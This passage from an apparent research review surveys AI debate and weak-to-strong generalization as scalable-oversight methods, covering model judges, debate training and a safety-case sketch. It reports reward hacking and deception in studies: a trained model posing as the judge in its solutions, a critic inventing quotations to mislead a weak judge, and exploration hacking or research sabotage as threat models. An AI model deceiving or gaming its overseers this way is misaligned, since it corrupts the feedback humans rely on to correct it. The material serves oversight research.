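The image debates had no protected evidence, and the judge could only compare each debater's claims with both debaters' descriptions. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with a false description could mislead the judge, and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image. A debater could then reveal a small part of the image, as the debaters in the digit experiment revealed pixels, but this would require a judge that can process images.

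## What changes when language models replace human judges

People judged Khan and colleagues' debates more accurately than a language model did. Several later studies used a weaker model instead of human judges, so what they show about human oversight depends on how similar the model is to a human judge.

If the protocols need a language model as the judge, they depend on language models even when they supervise a successor that is a different kind of system.

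### Why researchers use weaker models as judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models instead of people as judges to reduce costs and run experiments faster. The study needed about five million model calls. A later study with both kinds of judge collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

With language models as judges, researchers can also control the gap in ability between debaters and judge more finely than they could with people. They can give the same debates to judges of different strengths, or pick a judge that solves a known share of the problems on its own.

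Researchers who use a weak model to judge a strong one assume that this resembles a person judging a superhuman AI. But a model and a person can be equally accurate on average and still be misled by different arguments. Kenton and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning prepares models better for answering questions directly than for judging debates. If so, experiments with model judges would underestimate how much debate can help human judges. They could also overestimate it, because models are trained on far more text than any person has read.

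### Results by type of task

Kenton and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argue both sides. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones. For some questions, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not, as in the QuALITY experiments. Other questions, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, had no article, so the debaters' only advantage was their ability. The remaining questions involved images that both the debaters and the judge could see.

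| Questions | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Article hidden from the judge | More accurate | More accurate, except with the weakest judge |
| No article | More accurate | More accurate with GPT-3.5, no clear difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro, less accurate with the weakest judge and with Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Images | More accurate | No clear difference (one judge) |

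Even on the first kind of question, every judge did best when it could read the article. On questions without an article, the weakest judge may not have been able to use the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and had little to learn from them. Kenton and colleagues consider the two judges of intermediate ability the most informative, and those judges gained little or nothing from debate.

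The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes debate's lead over consultancy less impressive. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have given anyway. On questions without an article, that answer was right 84% of the time. But the judge was about as likely to agree with a wrong choice as with a right one, so its verdicts would have rewarded the consultant's mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

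A judge's accuracy can itself be misleading, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out. Suppose an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are right so often that this judge would score very well, although there would be no oversight at all. They propose measuring how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth:

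log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system has argued for that. If the two are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. The difference is zero if the judge finds the system equally convincing whichever answer it argues for.

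One experiment tested oversight protocols on 100 school mathematics problems, with one small model as the judge. Debate rewarded the truth most. Consultancy rewarded it less than having the judge ignore the AI system altogether, perhaps because questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that such tests work only because language models will argue for a true or a false answer when told to. If a successor to these models couldn't follow that instruction, researchers would need separate honest and dishonest versions of it to run the same comparison.

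### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge could see the problem and the proposed answer. One copy of a strong model (the proposer) wrote the answer, and another copy (the critic) agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. Neither had to argue for an assigned side. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its answer with no critic.

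The study scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly. The researchers also reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the claims itself.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked claims: consultancy → debate |
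|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could when shown only the answer. It did not help in the last two, where the critic had no such advantage. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so being better at checking was not enough to make debate help.

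The judge also had to test the critic's objection. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a program meant to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The program rejected *s* only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic suggested *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

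In a case where debate failed, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

When debate worked, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. This is useful in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it. But in those pairings the judges' scores came within three points of the critic's, so much of their improvement may have come from having a critic that was usually right. The experiment didn't test a critic trained to mislead judges.

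Elasky and colleagues caution that they tested only five pairings, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. When the judge was given a simpler instruction, the gain in the first pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Removing the rebuttals made almost no difference in the pairings where debate helped. In the training runs of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, however, an extra rebuttal helped a weakened judge more than a stronger one.

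### Widening the gap

Joshua Engels and colleagues tested four oversight games in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025): debate, the party game Mafia, a task about backdoors in computer code, and war games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that oversight worked less often in all four as the overseen system grew stronger. Engels and colleagues were interested in nested oversight, in which each model supervises the next stronger one.

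Small failure rates matter in such a chain because one bad link could pass poor feedback to all the later ones. If five links each worked 90% of the time, independently, the whole chain would work only 59% of the time. A successor paradigm would add a link where the kind of system changes as well as its strength, and experiments between language models can't show how often such a link would work.

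If the judge is too weak to settle a dispute, the AI systems might be able to settle it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had two models look for the point their disagreement depended on. Either could then adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, weak model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate.

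However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the two models reason reliably and follow the instruction to look for the truth. They also prove that when the models usually end up agreeing, the result depends little on the judge's ability, which makes their judge similar to the one that always believes the AI system. Their method may produce better answers from honest models, but their results are weak evidence that a judge could supervise dishonest ones.

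### People and models judging the same debates

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared human and model judges directly. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, debated 100 questions about ten developments in science and technology, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and neither had an article hidden from the judge.

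Every question offered a true and a false statement. In one question, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the false one was that the government had only supported exploratory research and later lost interest. Someone who thinks reliable supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably choose the false statement.

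Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence, read the debate, and then chose again. About half started with the right general belief about the topic and half with the wrong one. The study had 507 participants divided among five conditions, so the main result comes from only about a fifth of them.

In that group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Among people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The debate group had started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a recovery from an unusually poor start. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them with others. Their accuracy rose after reading, from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Debate probably helped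 people, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The model judges started from a very different position than the human judges. The researchers tested them first with their existing knowledge and then with instructions to hold a right or a wrong general belief about the topic.

| Judge | Own beliefs: before → after debate | Induced beliefs: before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | – |
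| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Among model judges with their own beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (*p* = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, though the change was slightly short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). Accuracy also fell for all three small open models, including a drop from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B.

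These figures do not show that people learn more from debate than models do, because people could have gained almost 59 points and Gemini 3 Flash at most seven. On net, debate reduced people's errors by about 28% and GPT-5.2's by 37%. Every large model was more accurate before reading a debate than people were afterwards.

The induced beliefs brought the models' starting accuracy much closer to people's, and two of the five models then improved significantly. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, though no model matched the 16-point gain in the main human group. It is unclear whether an induced belief works like a real one. Each model was asked to answer from the assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept the wrong answer may only have been following the first instruction.

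The earlier *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) compared human and model judges on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Models with assigned personas judged more accurately than either people or models without them. The October researchers used similar methods to induce beliefs, but their models were about as accurate as people. How well a model stands in for a person therefore seems to depend on how experimenters give it human-like beliefs.

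The October researchers suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less well when the judge has to give up a belief. This would explain why Khan and colleagues' model judges gained so much from debates about stories they couldn't read. It would also mean one debate could help a judge and another could harm it, depending on what the judge already believed.

### Mistakes that repeat, and juries

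A judge's random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with, because developers can ask again or ask several judges. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three judges is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. But if all seven make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 60% of the time.

Systematic errors are mistakes that many judges share, or that one judge always makes on the same questions. They are dangerous in debate because a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes a partial remedy. The remedy assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, *ε*, but that nobody knows which ones.

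Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes, but only on a fraction *ε* of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that tolerates errors on that fraction of questions. The protocol of Li and colleagues similarly required Alice's arguments to tolerate false answers to some of her sub-claims.

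The difficulty is knowing which questions to count. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters might focus most of their disputes on that 1%. UK AISI notes that developers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but still have to assume that the judge is usually right about them. A reader of the proposal asked how anyone could measure *ε* for questions whose answers nobody knows. One reply was that, for some questions, larger teams of experts with more time could provide better answers to compare against.

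Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2026) call exploiting judges' errors *judge hacking*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports their argument that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a jury of diverse judges might reduce the danger. The October researchers tested several kinds of jury.

When the researchers combined individual human verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further gain.

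Juries of models were less successful. Votes among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve significantly after a debate. When three copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Copies in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and more often when the minority was right.

In seven-member panels that mixed different models, by contrast, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority members were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. But these panels had scored 61.3% before they read the debate, so their net gain was only three points. The panels mixed personas as well as models, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The debaters argued for fixed statements and were not trained to exploit any judge, so the experiment didn't test the danger that worries Voudouris and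 colleagues most.

According to *Jagged Judges* (2026), model judges also often reverse their verdicts when someone challenges them, and their accuracy on questions with known answers is a poor predictor of how stable their verdicts are. Debate exposes a judge to such challenges because one side always has a reason to dispute the judge's first impression.

### What a model judge adds to the requirements

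A language model can judge only the kinds of input it can process. Three of the four judges that Kenton and colleagues used could read only text, so the image questions had just one judge, which was the same model as the debaters. Human judges can look at images and video directly, as people did in 2017 when they compared clips of simulated robots.

A model judge also relies on what it learned from human writing. In the October study, models with their own beliefs answered about 80% of the questions correctly before reading a debate, compared with 48% for people. This knowledge helps when people have written about the subject of a dispute, but it would help much less in judging a successor that had learned chemistry by running its own experiments.

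The judge and the debaters may also have learned the same mistakes. If they all learned a false claim from similar texts, an honest opponent might never challenge it, and the judge wouldn't notice the omission. Judges may even favour arguments from their own model family. Kenton and colleagues speculate that this is why Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest.

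Even if AI architectures change, developers could still use an old language model to judge a new kind of system, as long as they could put that system's output into text. The old model's knowledge would be unchanged, and it would probably share fewer mistakes with a system trained on different data. Adhikari and Lapata's text-only judge of debates about images is a small precedent, although it gained very little when the strongest model debated.

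The text would have to include whatever decides the question. If the new system described its own work, the judge might miss anything the description left out. A log of a robot's movements would be harder to fake, but a language model, like a person, might not be able to tell from thousands of numbers whether the robot's arm will hit a shelf. A critic would have to point to the moment of the collision, as the critic in the tree problem pointed to one failing input. The judge could then check that moment in a simulator.

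A successor that couldn't write would need another model to put its objections into words. If a language model also had to find the objections, it would have to be better than the judge at spotting faults in the new system's work, and it might not be. The old judge also wouldn't improve as the systems it judged did, and Engels and colleagues' results suggest that its success rate would then fall.

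Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers run a test before relying on a language model judge. Developers would take a small sample of work whose quality they already know, measure whether the critic is more accurate than the judge, then read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The test doesn't depend on how the system that produced the work is built, but it requires questions that people can already answer.

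## Training models to win debates

Almost none of the models in the last two sections were trained to debate. The experiments measured how often a judge reaches the right verdict when ordinary models write the arguments. But debate is meant to supply a reward for training, and a model trained on that reward will learn to write arguments that win more often. Suppose a judge accepts any wrong solution that describes its result as "well known". If only one wrong solution in a hundred does this before training, the judge will do well in a test, but after training every wrong solution might do it.

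Training also changes what researchers need to measure. In the 2018 design, users receive only the answer, so a protocol is good if it improves the answers. Accurate verdicts are useful mainly because they lead to better answers.

### Early attempts with hidden stories

In 2023, Anthropic trained debaters from Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Each debater argued for an assigned answer and earned more reward when the judge favoured that answer more strongly. The judge was trained on the correct answers at the same time, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so the gain probably came from training the judge. That training is possible only where people already know the answers.

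In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael instead kept the judge fixed while training the debaters. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, but its accuracy showed no such trend when it judged consultants trained to persuade it. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants appeared to quote less. The debaters' win rates with this judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under a second judge not used in training. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

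The judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases where it read speeches from two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Rebuttals therefore seem to have contributed little, and most of the benefit came from the judge seeing evidence for both answers.

Because both studies assigned the answers, training could teach the debaters to argue better but not to choose better answers.

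### Mathematics with a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, the model chose its own answers. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Each debate had four steps.

1. Alice reasons about a problem in private and writes a solution.
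2. Bob, who is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both texts and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, *r*, and Bob's is 1 − *r*.

If Alice wins six of the eight votes, for example, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The same network is trained to play both roles, while the judge's weights stay fixed. Working alone, the judge model solved 66.7% of the problems held back from training. Alice began slightly below that level but soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

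They compared debate with two other ways of rewarding Alice.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| The judge reads her solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge reads her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. This estimate comes from three training runs without Bob, four with him and one with the correct answers. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak of the two judged methods. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

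### Why the plateau matters more than the peak

When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising after her accuracy had started to fall. To see whether the judge was getting worse, the researchers used a measure called the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If the judge accepts *a* right solutions and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right ones and *d* wrong ones, then

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*)).

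A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.63. If it later accepts 69 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones, the share of solutions it accepts rises from 75% to 96%, but its MCC falls to 0.20.

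The judge's MCC fell steadily in the runs without Bob. Alice learned to pose as the judge or as Bob in comments she added to her solutions. She did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point difference between the peaks. When training without Bob, developers with an answer key could stop at the peak, but they could also train on the answers directly. Developers training a model to plan a transit system would have no key, and the rising reward would encourage them to continue past the peak.

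The experiment also suggests that tricks spread easily from one problem to another. Rewards on training problems and held-back problems were closer together when a judge gave them than when they were based on the correct answers. The researchers suggest that this is because a judge may have the same weaknesses on every problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

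### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob can exploit the judge too. In early runs where his long critiques dominated, he won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits kept the game balanced, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers think that training with debate will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. A drawback of the limits is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

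Even with the limits, Bob did not become an honest critic. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also complained about ambiguities in the problem that didn't matter. He often conceded that a solution was right early in training but rarely did by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem.

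In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team compares Bob to a defence attorney, who must argue his side whether or not it is right. Developers keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob may lie as long as Alice's answers improve. One test gives this view some support. The researchers told Alice to give wrong answers and, in some runs with the weakened judge, told Bob to mislead the judge. Training overrode Alice's instructions, and her accuracy peaked at a similar level to ordinary debates, though Bob kept fabricating errors. The researchers call this a fairly mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

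Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment. They trained a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters on easier mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The model's solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by limiting its private reasoning. The two studies also used different models and training methods, so it is hard to tell why judge exploitation got worse in only one of them.

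Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse because training responds to differences in reward. If a critic persuades the judge to reject 70% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones, right solutions receive three times as much reward on average. The model can learn from that difference, but the verdicts are too unreliable to use for checking its work. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews these studies and still regards how to keep models from exploiting the judge as an open problem.

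### Whether the critic has to learn

Developers could use an existing language model to criticise a new kind of AI if the critic needed no training. But if the critic has to improve along with the system it criticises, that system may have to criticise its own work.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reported in 2026 that an untrained critic may be enough. Its researchers imitated training by selecting the best of many samples. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if Alice submitted the best of *n* solutions and Bob responded with the best of *m* critiques.

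Arcadia Alignment tested 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, choosing the solution that the judge rated highest made Alice less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting better critiques made no significant difference on average on any of the three kinds of problem. Arcadia Alignment cautions that its problems may have been too easy, or its selection too weak, for a better critic to matter.

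The DeepMind researchers concluded the opposite. In their preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, so they consider it essential to train Bob along with Alice. The two results may differ because choosing among 50 solutions can only find tricks the model already uses. Training can develop a new trick and spread it to every problem, as happened when Alice posed as the judge, and a frozen critic can't adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't show how behaviour spreads between problems. The DeepMind result is therefore the better guide to long training, though a tentative one.

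Bob may know that a solution is wrong and still fail to persuade the judge. He learned to recognise wrong solutions well when the DeepMind researchers trained him with the correct answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that its verdict may be too hard to change.

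### What a safety case needs from training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by inventing results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back a research paper, then the developers reset the data centre. The argument has four parts.

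1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
4. So few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The second part relies on the equilibrium proofs and on judges without serious systematic errors. The first part requires the agent to have explored the game thoroughly during training. An agent could prevent this through exploration hacking, which means avoiding a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, Bob might never mention a certain kind of flaw, and the rewards would then level off as if the players had found their best strategies. Buhl and colleagues suggest a test in which developers freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably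 wasn't avoiding better strategies. But they do not yet know how to guarantee sufficient exploration, and they call this a major gap.

The DeepMind researchers tested whether Alice and Bob had settled on stable strategies by matching each version of them with opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and Bob about 25%. There was no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters forget how to catch lies. This is encouraging, but the test can't reveal a strategy that neither player ever tried, and it might miss a slower cycle.

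Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind. The models exploited the estimator or settled into uninformative play rather than learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou conclude that training on a game may not produce honest models even if the game's equilibrium favours honesty. They argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, but their models had only about a billion parameters and may have been too weak to break a question about a long story into useful claims.

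The third part of the safety case requires training to continue after deployment. The developers use debate to judge everything the agent does, and regularly retrain it on the verdicts. This is meant to stop the agent from behaving well in training and differently in use. This approach would also suit a successor that keeps learning from its work.

The fourth part requires low stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Buhl and colleagues limit the total harm over *T* decisions to the order of

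*ρk*√*T* + *ρεT*,

where *ρ* is the greatest harm that one decision can do, *k* is the delay before retraining, and *ε* is the error rate that remains at the game's approximate equilibrium. Per decision, the first term shrinks as *T* grows, but the second stays at *ρε*. With an error rate of 1%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions makes about ten bad ones. Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that it makes them where they do the most damage, so successful sabotage must require many more than ten. A system that controls heavy machinery might not qualify, because a single wrong movement could kill someone.

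The paper also has to pass several debates before anyone uses it. A dishonest critic would make this check much less useful. For example, if each debate had a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound paper, and the errors were independent, only about 17% of sound papers would pass five debates. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Which conditions a successor would share

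Some of these conditions, such as the need for neither player to dominate, would apply to any system that learns from a judge's verdicts. Bob had the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before he wrote his critique, and a robot controller that criticised another's plan would have the same advantage. Exploration and convergence are also problems for reward-based training in general. The DeepMind researchers had to make learning four times slower to keep two players stable. They also suspect that strong training will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. Simulated game agents that did not use language learned to exploit frozen reward models, which supports this.

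Other conditions depend more on language models. The debaters in all these studies could write readable arguments before debate training began. Arnesen and colleagues first trained theirs on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, and Anthropic dropped the exchange of rebuttals because its earlier models had been too incoherent to debate over several rounds. A network with random weights would write gibberish, and the judge would reject nearly all of it, leaving almost no difference in reward to learn from. AlphaZero could start from random play because even a badly played game of Go has a winner. A successor without pretraining on human writing would probably need demonstrations, or tasks easy enough that its first attempts sometimes succeed.

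The judge's preference for long critiques and the word limit that controlled it are also specific to this setting. The same limit might work if a language model judged written critiques of a new system. A judge watching robot movements might instead favour smooth motion, and the developers would have to discover and counter that preference.

Developers might notice the problem from the results alone, as when Bob won almost every debate. But when Alice posed as the judge, her rising reward looked like progress, and without an answer key the developers would have had to read her solutions to find out what she was doing. They could read them because she wrote in English. The same kind of trick could be much harder to recognise in a stream of motor commands.

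## Weak-to-strong generalization and what pretraining supplies

Debate and amplification can make a supervisor's judgments more accurate, but some will still be wrong. A model trained on those judgments might copy the mistakes, or it might learn what the supervisor was trying to judge and become better at judging it than the supervisor, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. The evidence so far suggests that this generalization depends on what the model learned before training on the supervisor's labels, so a mediocre judge may not be enough for every architecture.

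### A small model supervising a large one

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published by OpenAI in December 2023, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Burns and colleagues followed three steps for each task.

1. They trained the small model on correct answers to some of the questions, then had it label others. Some of its labels were wrong.
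2. They trained a large pretrained model on those labels alone.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

All the models had the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

The performance gap recovered here is

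(result − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on correct answers 90%, and the large model trained on the small model's labels 78%. Training on those labels closes 18 of the 30 points between the small model and the large model trained on correct answers, so the performance gap recovered is 60%. EleutherAI, a research group that ran its own version of the experiment, points out that a large model that copied the small one perfectly, mistakes included, would recover 0%. Khan and colleagues used a different baseline and ceiling to measure the gap closed by debate, so the percentages are not comparable.

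### Results on language, chess and human preferences

The results varied a lot between tasks. The language tasks were 22 standard sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. In chess, the model had to find the best move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered with weak labels alone | What improved it |
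|---|---|---|
| Language | More than 20% even across very wide gaps, often more than 50% for the largest models | Confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, more than 40% across some small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never more than 20% | Extra training on the answers without the preferences: roughly 10 to 20 points more |

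A loss is the quantity that training reduces, and the confidence loss rewards the large model for trusting its own answers. The model learns from a mixture of two targets,

(1 − *α*) × weak label + *α* × own answer,

where its own answer is rounded to 0 or 1, and *α* rises to 0.75 for the largest models. If the small model gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the large model leans towards true, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. The large model can then keep its answer when it disagrees with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues also set the rounding so that half of the answers in each batch came out as true, because they had balanced the questions that way. This made little difference on most tasks, but it does limit the method to questions with a few possible answers. According to OpenAI's own summary of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-4 trained this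 way by a model at the level of GPT-2 typically ended up somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the language tasks.

In chess, larger models recovered less of the performance gap with any given supervisor. Some models trained by a much weaker supervisor solved fewer puzzles after training than before. Results improved when the smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which then taught the next, but this method brought only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

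Reward modelling is closest to how developers use human judgments, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without additional methods.

### A version with images

An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes an experiment that involved no language. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two networks trained with DINO, a method of learning from unlabelled images. Burns and colleagues left these networks unchanged and trained only a final layer on AlexNet's labels.

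| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student with AlexNet's labels | Student with correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The DINO networks were pretrained on unlabeled pictures, so their results are good evidence that weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require pretraining on text. However, people mostly photograph things they have words for, so a network that groups photographs by appearance will come close to many human categories. Readings from a robot's joints may not match human categories as well.

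*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists later work extending the method to larger vision models, to reasoning tasks, and to better labels from several weak supervisors or from debate. Of the later studies, those on why the effect occurs matter most for a change of architecture.

### Labels that pick out a concept the model already has

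Burns and colleagues expected the effect because a strong pretrained model should already represent the concept that the labels are about. For example, a model that can write complicated code has probably learned the difference between code that does what the user asked and code that doesn't. The supervisor's labels then only have to identify which of the model's many distinctions is the intended one, and labels that are mostly right can do that. Wu and Sahai proved in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025) that labels barely better than guessing can be enough in an idealised model under special assumptions.

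Some of the 2023 results fit this explanation. Larger models agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues also used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a network's internal activations. A probe trained on correct answers was right 72% of the time on the original pretrained model and 78% of the time after the model had trained on weak labels, so training on those flawed labels had made the correct concept easier to find inside the model. For comparison, training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%.

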